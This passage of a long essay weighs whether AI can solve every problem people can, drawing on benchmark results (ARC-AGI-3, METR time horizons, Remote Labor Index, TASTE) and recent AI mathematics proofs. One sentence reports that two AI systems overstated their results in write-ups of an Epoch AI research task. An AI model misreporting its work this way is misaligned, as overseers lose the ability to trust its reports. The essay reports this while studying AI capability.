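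The difficulty and risk of gathering missing information vary widely. The chess program AlphaZero generated its own experience by playing against itself and surpassed every human player within hours. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with self-driving cars, which took more than two decades to develop because engineers could not safely let unproven cars learn on the roads. They expect similar delays wherever new knowledge requires experiments on people or organisations, as in drug testing and economic policy. They think societies should not let such experiments expand rapidly for the sake of AI development.

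Intelligence can reduce some of the delay in testing medical treatments. To detect an increase in five-year survival from 65 to 70 percent, researchers would usually need about 1,400 patients in each of two groups, and they would have to wait five years after the last patient joined. A better scientist, human or artificial, might choose a more promising drug and avoid several failed trials. But the five-year wait would remain unless someone found an earlier sign that reliably predicted survival, and checking that sign would require patients whose outcomes were already known.

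## Which problems can people solve alone that current AI cannot?

Neither people nor AI systems can solve a problem when the information it requires doesn't exist yet. Many other problems contain everything a solver needs, and a person may be able to solve some that an AI cannot, which would refute the inclusion claim. Some researchers look for such problems by giving people and models the same questions and comparing their mistakes. Others collect tasks that people have already done and count how many an AI can do.

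### Do people and models find the same questions hard?

*HUME* (El Assadi, Chung and colleagues, 2025) compared people with nine language models on 19 sets of questions, each covering one task in one language. The tasks included identifying the mood of a message, rating how similar two sentences were, and ranking search results by relevance. People averaged 81.2 percent and the best model 76.1 percent. The sets that people found hard were often hard for the models too. The rank correlation between difficulty for people and difficulty for models was 0.52, but with only 19 sets, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8.

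If a person and a model each get three quarters of a set right, averages like these don't show whether they missed the same questions. Some of the answer keys were also doubtful. When people had to choose the emotion that a message expressed, they matched the official answer only 45.8 percent of the time and often disagreed with each other. With an arbitrary answer key, all sensible solvers lose marks on the same questions, which can make it look as if people and models share a weakness.

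El Assadi and colleagues found that people had their clearest advantage over language models at ordering search results, where people scored 88.3 percent and the best language model scored 78.0 percent. But the best embedding model, a type of AI that turns texts into lists of numbers so that a computer can compare their meanings, scored 94.8 percent. Testing only chatbots would therefore have wrongly suggested that people are better than current AI at this task.

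*Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (Tuck and Verma, 2025) compares people and language models on the New York Times's daily Spelling Bee. The puzzle gives players seven letters and asks for words of at least four letters that use only those seven and always include a particular one. If the letters are A, G, I, L, N, O and W, and W is compulsory, "wagon" counts but "along" does not. Tuck and Verma had results from 10,000 players for each of 58 puzzles, and they ran 39 language model setups on the same puzzles. A word's difficulty for players correlated with its difficulty for models at between 0.28 and 0.42, depending on the model.

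Some words that nearly all the players found were almost invisible to the models:

| Word | Players who found it | Model attempts that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| data | 91% | 94% |
| papa | 89% | 96% |
| annotation | 86% | 97% |
| illicit | 84% | 98% |

The models could apply the rules, since their final answers never included a forbidden letter, but they did not produce the words. Tuck and Verma suspect that the models favour common letter patterns, which makes them less likely to produce words with doubled or repeated letters, but their experiment did not test this hypothesis.

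Thirty of the 39 setups used open Qwen3 models, none of them large, and a setting that discourages repetition may have made "papa" harder for them. But the Qwen models don't explain the whole result, because the nine setups with stronger models (Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-mini) also usually missed "data". That word was an answer in five puzzles, and only about 12 of the 195 attempts found it. Even if all 12 came from those nine setups, they missed it in at least 33 of their 45 attempts.

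The players were not quite unaided, because the Spelling Bee site offers hints such as how many words remain for each starting letter. The models had to answer from the prompt alone. A short program with a word list would find all four words immediately. The study therefore gives good counterexamples to the inclusion claim for certain 2025 models working without tools, but not for AI systems that can run code.

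van Noord and Voors (2026), in *The Shared Word*, tested a much stronger model on 200 Dutch word puzzles. Each puzzle gives three clues to one word. The answer to one of them is *advocaat*, which can mean a lawyer, a drink similar to eggnog, or the football coach Dick Advocaat. Three native speakers attempted each puzzle and got 54 percent right on average. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from July 2026, got 88.8 percent right without internet access. The model attempted every puzzle six times, with the clues in a different order each time, so the failures in the last column of this table are averages for one run.

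| People who solved the puzzle | Puzzles | Sol's accuracy | Sol's failures per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of three | 43 | 72.5% | 11.8 |
| One | 47 | 90.4% | 4.5 |
| Two | 53 | 93.4% | 3.5 |
| All three | 57 | 95.3% | 2.7 |

Sol solved most of the puzzles that none of the three people could solve, but it did worse on those than on the others. One likely reason is that models learn from text that people wrote, so words that people rarely see are also rare in the training data. Van Noord and Voors found that more common answers were easier for both people and models.

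These numbers support the weak inclusion claim, that AI failure makes human failure more likely. All three people failed on 21.5 percent of the puzzles overall, but on about 53 percent of the ones Sol got wrong. A person given the puzzles Sol failed can be expected to solve about 29 percent of them, compared with 54 percent of puzzles overall.

The strict claim allows no exceptions, so a positive correlation cannot establish it. In a typical run, Sol missed 22 or 23 puzzles, and at least one of the three people had solved about 11 of those. Each of the 11 is a counterexample if the claim is about a single run of Sol. Nearly all of them disappear when AI is allowed more attempts. Van Noord and Voors tested 27 setups of various models, and only four of the 200 puzzles went unsolved by every setup in all six clue orders. If "current AI" means all of those models together, at most those four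 puzzles can be counterexamples. This gives AI many more attempts than the three people, who had one each, but the strict claim only requires that the number of attempts be stated, not that it be equal.

### Nine months of ARC-AGI-3

ARC Prize designs its puzzle tests around the difference between what people and AI can solve. ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, consists of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things, then plan how to reach the goal. People have solved every game, though not necessarily the same person each time. AI systems scored about 0.5 percent at launch, which made ARC-AGI-3 a very clear counterexample to the inclusion claim.

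By July the score had risen to 7.8 percent. That month OpenAI's researchers were puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly on simple games when it had already solved long-standing open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the model did badly because it lost its earlier reasoning as it played in the official harness. OpenAI enabled two settings, one that kept this reasoning and one that condensed the conversation when it grew long. With these settings, Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

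Under ARC Prize's standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it saves, much like Turing's forgetful clerk. ARC Prize also allows a "provider adapter", a harness that preserves the model's reasoning between moves. The September scores below come from ARC Prize. The others come from Faisal's (2026) *ARC Prize 2026*, a report on the results that the foundation released on December 4.

| Model | Reported in | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
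|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |

ARC Prize sensibly uses the standard harness to compare companies' models on equal terms. For a comparison with people, the adapter seems fairer, because a person playing these games also remembers what they were thinking a minute ago. With the adapter, ARC-AGI-3 stopped being a serious example of a problem people can solve alone and AI cannot in September, less than six months after its launch. GPT-6 Astra also needed fewer moves than the median person on 96 percent of the levels.

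Better models raised scores, as did better harnesses. With the standard harness alone, the best score rose from 62.7 percent in September to 81.2 percent in December, when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led. More reasoning also lowered GPT-6 Astra's total cost. With the same harness, it scored 38.6 percent for about $48,000 at a medium reasoning setting and 62.7 percent for about $26,000 at the highest. It finished games in fewer moves when it reasoned more, which saved more money than the extra reasoning cost.

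Systems with much less computing power could also play the games. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry to the foundation's public contest that scored 75.56 percent in nine hours on a single graphics card, using an openly available model and no internet. The system kept files of rules it had confirmed, guesses it had ruled out, and scripts it could reuse. Frieder attributes the result to many design and training choices rather than to any single one. Under the contest's limits, though, people still did better. The winning entry scored 72.56 percent, and nobody claimed the $700,000 grand prize.

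A claim in July 2026 that AI could not play these games would have been as much about a particular harness as about a model, and it would have been out of date within two months. The March models' score of 0.5 percent could reflect weak models, a poor harness, or both, since nobody seems to have rerun them with a better harness. The winning contest score on the older ARC-AGI-2 puzzles also rose quickly, from 24.03 percent in 2025 to 91.25 percent in 2026.

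### The work that AI still fails

ARC-AGI-3 consists of games made only to test AI, but the Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, uses freelance projects that clients had paid for. Human judges compare the AI's work with the professional's, and the index is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good. The best AI agent scored 2.5 percent when the index appeared. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, and about 21 percent each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

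That is a sixteenfold rise in 13 months, and it still means failure on more than half of the projects. Different models may succeed on different projects, so one model's failures do not show what AI as a whole can do. But the three scores add up to only about 83 percent, so even if no two models had succeeded on the same project, all three would have failed on about one project in six.

Those projects are among the best counterexamples to the inclusion claim as of late 2026, with some qualifications. The professionals had ordinary software, and some may have used AI. An AI result that is slightly worse than the professional's counts as a failure, though a client in a hurry might accept it. The models might also do better with more attempts or another harness, as they did on ARC-AGI-3. Because a professional had completed every project, the index contains none that AI could finish and freelancers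 could not.

The *June 2026 progress report* (2026) from METR, an evaluation nonprofit, describes AI agents that could recreate complex programs without seeing the original code, a task that would take people weeks. It found agents significantly weaker on challenges that required strategic judgment, stealth or an understanding of what an opponent would do. The report drew partly on eight open-ended tasks, which ranged from breaking into METR's own systems to finding a way to imitate sunlight.

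In November, METR published further results alongside figures showing that the length of software task AI can complete was still growing fast. METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability and had its own researchers score the designs, and they found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

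The first of these results is fairly strong evidence against the strict claim, because researchers were designing useful tests of AI long before AI could help them much. But the result depends on the taste of one organisation's staff, who may prefer designs that resemble their own. METR's own account of the work, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that models are also getting better at tasks that are hard to score.

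### Inventing a method and judging an idea

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Epoch AI, 2026) tested two AI systems on a problem that people had already solved. Each system had to invent a method for training AI models that was as good as a recent human one it had never seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's improvement, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are weak evidence of whether they could have invented it.

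The comparison favours people, so this may not be a problem that people can solve and AI cannot. Epoch AI chose a method that had worked. Many researchers try to improve AI training, and most of their ideas presumably fail, so the test compares the best result from a large group over a long period with the results of two AI systems on a fixed budget. A fairer test would give the same assignment, time and computing budget to several researchers who had not heard of the method, and they might well score near zero. The inventors of a recent training method may also have had help from AI, in which case the method doesn't show what unaided people can do.

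Still, if a test compares several years of unaided work by a whole profession with an AI given a few thousand dollars, the result is evidence against the claim only at those budgets. It doesn't show what the AI would do with a budget closer to the profession's.

Research also involves choosing which idea to pursue. Baig, Joren and Benton's *TASTE* (2026) asked models to pick the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. The best model agreed with experts' verdicts 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for people. In November, Sarah Wang's *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (2026) reported a rerun with three newer models. Two scored close to the 50 percent expected by chance, and the third scored lower.

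With only 92 pairs, random guessing would usually score between 40 and 60 percent. The best model's original score was therefore barely distinguishable from guessing, and the newer models' scores don't show that judgment has got worse. They don't suggest it has improved either, although the same companies' models advanced a great deal in other areas over those months. The human lead is harder to attribute to chance. But the answer key consists of expert opinions, and other people disagreed with it on nearly a quarter of the pairs. A model with sound but unconventional judgment would also score badly.

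Another test of research judgment had the opposite result. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) used eight open-ended AI research tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while a separate coding agent, the same throughout, did the programming. Compared with the best attempt on each task by 24 recruited human experts, Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient in its use of computing power for experiments. AI systems' efficiency on these tasks had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

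AI systems choose experiments better than experts but cannot tell a good proposal from a bad one, which may be because the tests differ. In TasteVal, the model gets the result of each experiment before it chooses the next one, so it can recover from a poor choice. In TASTE, it gets one guess and no results. TasteVal also measures progress on a task, whereas TASTE measures agreement with experts. A model or a person could therefore do well on TasteVal and poorly on TASTE.

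### What the remaining failures have in common

People still outperform AI at physical tasks such as making coffee, as Moravec's paradox describes. Many of the other failures involve slow or unclear feedback. Nobody can tell within minutes whether a research proposal is good or whether a new test of AI will be useful. By contrast, software tests and proof assistants give clear pass-or-fail results.

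How quickly and clearly a result can be checked may matter because developers train models partly by reinforcement learning. A model attempts a problem many times, and training adjusts it to make the successful attempts more likely, which requires a way to score each attempt. If a check takes ten seconds, one computer can perform about three million a year. If judging a research direction takes three months, the same computer can check about four a year, and people may disagree about whether even those succeeded. According to Newsroom America's summary, MIT Technology Review's account of the METR results gives the same explanation for the difference between coding and judgment.

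Data from inside AI companies fits this picture. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, notes that OpenAI has acknowledged a similar gap in its own figures. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that the task lengths estimated from benchmark scores are 33 times longer than those AI can handle four times out of five in OpenAI's own work, and 41 times longer for Google. Naam, who argued in 2014 that complexity would slow AI's self-improvement, attributes the difference to the messiness of real work. But the benchmark-based estimates are extrapolations, which may account for some of the difference.

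Several results do not fit the pattern. A Spelling Bee player can check in a second whether "data" is allowed, yet 2025 models still missed it. The games in ARC-AGI-3 have definite goals that a computer can check, yet AI scored almost zero on them in March 2026. So AI can fail for other reasons even when feedback is quick, although those two failures were comparatively easy to fix with a tool, a better harness or a newer model. AI can evidently also improve fast when feedback is unclear. People judge freelance work by opinion, and AI's score on it rose from 2.5 to 41.3 percent in about a year.

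The pattern may also come partly from how people measure AI. Developers can see their progress on tasks with clear answers, so they work on those until the tests are no longer useful. The tasks left on any list of AI failures then tend to be ones where success is hard to judge. According to *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, evaluators of such abilities have to rely on imperfect AI judges or count how many human answers the model also finds. The second method gives no credit for a good answer that people missed. The essay suggests that most researchers therefore form their opinions from daily use, where a model's research ideas often need major changes before they are good enough.

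People do not do especially well with slow feedback either. If experts agree about research proposals only about three quarters of the time, and most proposals take months to test, experts have had little chance to improve their judgment. The human advantage in these areas could therefore be real but modest, in which case AI could overtake people more easily than the models' poor scores suggest.

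Another explanation is that AI cannot invent. ARC Prize seems to take this view, because it is designing its next test, ARC-AGI-4, around what it calls the "invention gap", with tasks that require new ideas and not just known ones. According to Faisal, it hopes to launch the test in early 2027. The October proof of the Unique Games Conjecture counts against this explanation, since an AI found it after people had failed for 24 years, and a computer could check the result. If ARC-AGI-4 scores answers automatically, as earlier versions do, it could help show whether the problem is slow feedback or an inability to invent. AI systems that can invent when feedback is quick should do well on it soon after launch. If they do badly even with a good harness, slow feedback will not be the reason.

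## Do problems people could solve only slowly count as beyond them?

The freelance projects that AI still fails take people hours or days, but other problems take decades. If those also count as problems people can solve, the inclusion claim requires AI to be able to solve every problem that people could eventually solve.

During the First World War, the English mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson calculated a six-hour weather forecast for a small part of Europe by hand. It took him nearly six weeks, and the result was badly wrong for unrelated reasons. He later estimated that 64,000 people, each working on a part of the globe, could calculate the weather as fast as it happened.

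Problems that people can solve only slowly are therefore not beyond them. Richardson had a method and lacked only colleagues. Classifying the finite simple groups, the building blocks of symmetry, was too much work for one lifetime, but about a hundred mathematicians finished it over roughly half a century, in a proof of more than ten thousand pages. If slow problems counted as impossible, cutting a research budget could make a problem impossible and restoring the money could make it possible again, although neither the problem nor the people had changed.

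One can also conclude that a problem is beyond people if they would solve it too late to use the answer. A forecast that arrives six weeks after the weather is useless, and nobody ever built the hall of human computers that was meant to produce forecasts in time. A cure found in 2090 will not help anyone who is ill now. Humanity might be able to solve a problem with enough time and staff, but no actual person, company or government can use that ability when it needs the answer.

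The two sides differ partly because they assume different budgets. But they also disagree about the factual question of how often extra people or money could make slow work fast enough.

### Faster, more numerous or better

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described three ways in which a mind could far surpass human ones. A speed superintelligence can do whatever a human mind can, but much faster. At a million times human speed, it would do a thousand years of thinking in under nine hours. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing mind or organisation, as Richardson's hall would have outperformed Richardson. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and vastly smarter, roughly as people are smarter than chimpanzees, which would not prove a theorem even if a million of them had a million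 years to try.

With unlimited time, people could make up for an AI's advantage in speed or numbers, so only an advantage in quality would put some problems permanently out of their reach. It is hard to tell from a result which advantage produced it, because a proof that arrives in a week could come from ordinary reasoning done very fast or from reasoning no person would have managed. Bostrom thinks a system with any one of these advantages could eventually create systems with the other two, so the distinction matters most when there is a deadline.

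In 2023, the AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed defining artificial general intelligence (AGI) relative to a time limit. An AI is a "t-AGI" if, on most cognitive tasks, it beats most human experts who are given time t for the task. A one-year AGI, for example, would beat experts who had a year for each task. Ngo extended the definition to groups of n experts working together for time t, and suggested thinking of superintelligence as a system that beats all eight billion people working together for a year.

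With this approach, nobody has to decide whether problems people could solve only slowly count as beyond them, because every comparison has its own time limit. But like the less demanding definitions of AGI, it doesn't settle the strict inclusion claim.

### Why more people do not always save time

Ngo needed separate numbers for people and time because one cannot always replace the other. Suppose a project would take one person ten years, and one of those years consists of steps that each depend on the step before. If the other nine years of work divide perfectly among n people, the project takes 1 + 9/n years. Ten people need 1.9 years and a hundred need 1.09, but no number of people can finish in less than a year. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law.

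Coordination also slows large groups down. Frederick Brooks, who had managed a huge software project at IBM, argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Experienced staff have to stop and train the newcomers, and everyone has more colleagues to keep informed. The number of pairs who might need to communicate rises from 45 in a group of ten to 4,950 in a group of a hundred.

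In 2009 the economist Benjamin Jones described another obstacle, which he called the burden of knowledge. Researchers have to learn what others have found before they can add to a field, and this takes longer as knowledge accumulates. Jones found that American inventors were getting their first patents at older ages, specialising more, and working more often in large teams. If a specialist needs ten years of training, a thousand new recruits will contribute little to a problem with a five-year deadline. A problem that requires ideas from two distant fields may have to wait until someone learns both or two specialists happen to meet.

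But long projects are often easier to divide than short ones. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, points out that several programmers can hardly share the work of fixing a bug that might take an hour, because each step depends on what the last one revealed. A month's work on an online shop splits fairly well, since one person can build the checkout while another builds the inventory system. Cotra, who works at METR, thinks that very few tasks are inherently a year long. A possible exception is a mathematician's work on a hard conjecture. Andrew Wiles spent about seven years, mostly alone, on the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that he announced in 1993, and it's doubtful that seven people like him would have finished in one year.

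Cotra reports that a colleague suggested the calendar time a large team needs may measure a task's difficulty better than the time one person needs. By that measure, most big software projects are less difficult than they look, and Fermat's Last Theorem is about as difficult as it looks. But dividing the work also takes time, and Cotra guesses that it might take two months to split a six-month project cleanly enough for people who never see the whole.

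### Turning human time into a scale

METR measures difficulty by one person's working time, an idea that *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* credits to Ngo. The method has five steps:

1. METR collects tasks that a computer can score, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. They range from picking out the shell script in a list of four files, which takes three seconds, to making a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster, which takes eight hours.
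2. Skilled people attempt the tasks. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs two hours and another needs eight, the task's length is √(2 × 8) = 4 hours.
3. An AI agent attempts every task several times, and each attempt counts as a success or a failure.
4. METR fits a curve to these results, which gives the probability of success for a task of any length.
5. The length at which this probability is 50 percent is the agent's time horizon.

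The curve in step 4 is

p = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the time horizon, and β controls how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. If β is 0.86 (with natural logarithms) and the horizon is ten hours, the agent has an 80 percent chance on a two-hour task and a 20 percent chance on a 50-hour task. These numbers are realistic, since in the original study the horizon for 80 percent success was about a fifth of the horizon for 50 percent.

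The horizon was two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, and about an hour for the best models in March 2025. Kinniment and colleagues report that by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The original study found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but by late 2026 they were doubling about every 3.6 months, or increasing tenfold each year.

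A 27-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes people, not how long the AI works on it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Short tasks also don't add up to a long one. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could do them in an hour.

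### What human time misses

A basic calculator with a ten-digit display shows how such a scale could fail. Multiplying 73,846 by 91,257 on paper takes a person a few minutes, because it involves 25 single-digit products. Multiplying a million by ten thousand only requires counting zeros. The calculator gets the long multiplication right, since the answer has ten digits, but shows an error for the easy one, because the answer has eleven. A time horizon for this calculator would be meaningless, since its failures depend on the length of the answer and not on how much work the problem takes a person.

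AI models have blind spots of this kind, as when the 2025 models missed "data" in the Spelling Bee. On METR's tasks, human time is a much better guide. It accounted for about 80 percent of the variation in average success across tasks in the original study. It predicts success on individual tasks less well. METR describes a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

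How long a task takes also depends on who does it. When METR timed people on repairs to its own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's human times are inflated for this and other reasons. METR had about three successful attempts per task in its main set, recruited people mostly through its staff's contacts, and paid them by the hour, though with bonuses for speed. If a task takes a contractor five hours but a specialist one, an employer of specialists who relies on the contractor's time will be much too impressed by an AI that completes it.

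A reanalysis from late November 2026 suggests that Witkin goes too far in concluding that nothing can save the graph. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were much less certain, since a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

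ErnestScribbler also looked at failed human attempts, which METR's averages leave out. In the original study, 272 of the 558 human attempts on the longer tasks failed. If only the quickest or luckiest people finish a task, their average time makes it look easier than it is. Including the failures lengthens the estimated times for hard tasks and raises AI horizons by 28 to 47 percent, so a ten-hour horizon becomes roughly 13 to 15 hours. This correction goes in the opposite direction to Witkin's.

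The doubling time could still be biased. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, those tasks would look too short and AI progress would look too slow. Witkin suspects that progress instead looks too fast, because specialists would save the most time on the longest tasks. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check.

For tasks that no one completed, METR estimated how long people would take. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) acknowledges that in January only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured human times. An estimate may be reasonable for a large but routine programming job. But a task that everyone failed might take people 20 hours, 200 hours, or forever, and giving it a length assumes that they could eventually finish it. So at the upper end, where the best models now are, the scale cannot show whether people are slow at a task or unable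 to do it.

The horizon also depends on the kind of work, as Naam found when comparing benchmark-based estimates with OpenAI's and Google's own work. A horizon of a day refers to well-defined software work that takes people a day, and the horizon can be far shorter for other kinds of work.

### About a century per problem

METR's method requires timing people as they solve a problem, so it can't be used where nobody can do that, as with most open problems in mathematics. For those, one can instead measure how long problems have usually stayed open before someone solved them.

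djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most-discussed, 32 were resolved in the six months before December 2026, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four. Finding counterexamples to false conjectures was not the main reason. Among the top 300 problems, these made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade.

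The count gives a rough estimate of how quickly people were solving these problems before. They resolved at most 31 in 34 years, or about 0.9 a year. With about a hundred problems to work on, each had at most a 0.9 percent chance of being resolved in a given year, so the average wait was about 110 years. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* found a similar figure for conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia. Half were resolved within about 100 years, which implies an average wait of about 144 years if the chance is the same every year.

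If people had continued at the earlier pace without AI, they would have solved only some of the 32 problems in any one lifetime:

| Further years of work | Chance of solving a given problem | Expected number solved out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9% | 3 |
| 40 | 31% | 10 |
| 100 | 60% | 19 |

So a mathematician starting a 40-year career could have expected to see about ten of them solved, without knowing which ones.

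These figures are rough, and selection effects distort them. People often mention a problem because it has resisted solution, so a list of much-discussed problems leaves out many that were solved quickly, and the average wait for all problems is shorter. If the list includes problems solved during those 34 years, fewer than a hundred were open at a typical moment, which would bring the average down to a little over 90 years. The 32 problems that AI solved were probably more accessible than most, so people might have solved them sooner than average too. On the other hand, some problems may have no solution within the usual axioms, and the wait for those would be endless.

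The time a problem has waited for an answer is also different from the time people have spent working on it. *167 Years, Then a Week* (Herbst, 2026) counts 26,000 years of waiting for problems that AI answered, or that someone claimed it had answered, in nineteen months. But a problem can wait a century while almost nobody thinks about it. The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a list of questions posed by Paul Erdős, many of them obscure. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 of them changed from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, and that some of these had been solved years earlier without the list's readers knowing. For such problems, a long wait is weak evidence about human ability.

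### Could people not prove the Riemann hypothesis, or had they not yet?

Mathematicians had given the Riemann hypothesis plenty of attention. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859, and it was arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics. It is the claim that certain zeros of a function (inputs where the function equals zero) all lie on a single line, which would mean that the prime numbers are spread about as evenly as they can be. djbinder recounts that Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, proved it with internal Claude models on November 20, 2026.

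By themselves, 167 years of failure to settle the Riemann hypothesis are weak evidence that people could not have done it. A problem of ordinary difficulty with a 0.9 percent chance of being solved each year has about a 22 percent chance of remaining unsolved for that long, or about 31 percent using AI Impacts' figure. The Riemann hypothesis received far more attention than most problems, however, which makes the long failure somewhat stronger evidence.

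Expert opinion doesn't help much more. Around 1920, the mathematician David Hilbert told an audience that he expected to live to see the Riemann hypothesis proved. He thought the youngest people present might see a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but that nobody in the room would live to see a proof that 2 to the power √2 is transcendental, meaning that it isn't the solution of any polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients. The last proof came in about ten years, Fermat's Last Theorem took more than seventy, and the Riemann hypothesis took over a hundred.

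Predictions about AI were no more accurate. In August 2026, an unreleased version of Claude tried and failed to prove the hypothesis, but according to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), it raised the known minimum share of zeros that satisfy the hypothesis from 41.6 to 67.2 percent. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said the hypothesis was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". That was a fair reading of the August result, but the proof came three months later.

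Better evidence comes from what the AI solutions contain. If a solution uses ideas that people already had, people could plausibly have found it eventually. OpenAI released hundreds of results on October 6, and Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected mathematicians' responses. Roman Sauer recognised one of his favourite techniques, which replaces one kind of geometric object with another, in the solutions to two very different problems. He was stunned by the solutions and called them "deeply creative", but they relied on a technique he had already used in a recent paper with Sabine Braun.

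Human groundwork also preceded OpenAI's September 2026 proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* notes that this was only the second of the seven Millennium Prize Problems to be solved. Quanta Magazine describes an earlier step from 2013, when Thomas Hou and Guo Luo used computer simulations to find a way a simpler set of fluid equations might break down.

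For some smaller results, researchers have estimated how long people would have needed. Javier Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tried Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve system on 67 problems. The system slightly improved the best known solution on 23, matched it on 36, and fell short on the other eight. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), Gómez-Serrano says an expert in the right area might have obtained any one of the results in a few months. At three months each, the 23 improvements would take experts from several fields nearly six years of work in total.

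This evidence suggests that people had not yet solved these problems, rather than that they could not, at least where the AI combined known tools. It isn't conclusive, because a proof can look reachable once someone has seen it, and the members of a profession may have every tool they need and still never combine them. We can't observe whether they would eventually have done so without AI.

AI has also attempted many problems that it has not yet solved. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI's October release contained 372 results from about 4,000 problems that the model had attempted. About 63 percent of the results were full solutions, so the model fully solved roughly 6 percent of the problems. Each result used very roughly $100 to $1,000 of computing. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, the cost per result was closer to $1,000 to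 $11,000. OpenAI reported a cost of under $2,000 per result for an earlier release of ten results, but Willison (2026) noted that the release did not include the number of failures. Without that number, nobody can compare an AI's success rate with the mathematics profession's.

### Years of work in days

For some tasks, people already have a reliable method and lack only time. In 2026, Jarred Sumner moved Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, to another programming language. Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes how one engineer supervising Claude converted its roughly 535,000 lines of code in 11 days. GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent, more than 800,000 lines, in about three and a half months. Engineer's Codex, in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026), reports that one engineer did most of this with a team's support and an AI bill of about $120,000,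 and estimated that a whole team would once have needed a year or two.

Programmers can rewrite a program without AI, but they often decide against it because the old program keeps changing while they work and the business has to pay for a year or more without getting new features. A task can be well within people's abilities and still never get done. If AI shortens the rewrite from two years to a few months, the main change is that people will be willing to do it.

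HAWK is a less clear case. It was a method for signing digital documents, designed to withstand quantum computers, and a candidate for a US standard. Experts had reviewed it for two years without finding a serious weakness. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found in 60 hours for about $100,000. The attack effectively halved HAWK's key strength. Cryptographers usually measure strength as a power of two, so halving a strength of 128 would cut an attacker's work from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2⁶⁴. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day.

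Two years is about 290 times as long as 60 hours, but that ratio overstates the difference in speed. The reviewers had other candidates to examine and other jobs to do, and nobody seems to have recorded how many hours they spent on HAWK. They might have found the same attack in the third year. But someone had to find it before companies began to rely on HAWK, because replacing a signature method already in use takes years, and an attacker may find the weakness first.

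### When slow belongs with "cannot"

These cases suggest a test. A slow problem belongs with those that people cannot solve if they are unlikely to finish before the answer loses its value, even with all the help that someone would really give them. In symbols, let D be the deadline, T the time that the best available team would need, and r the required reliability. The problem counts as beyond unaided people if

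P(T ≤ D) < r.

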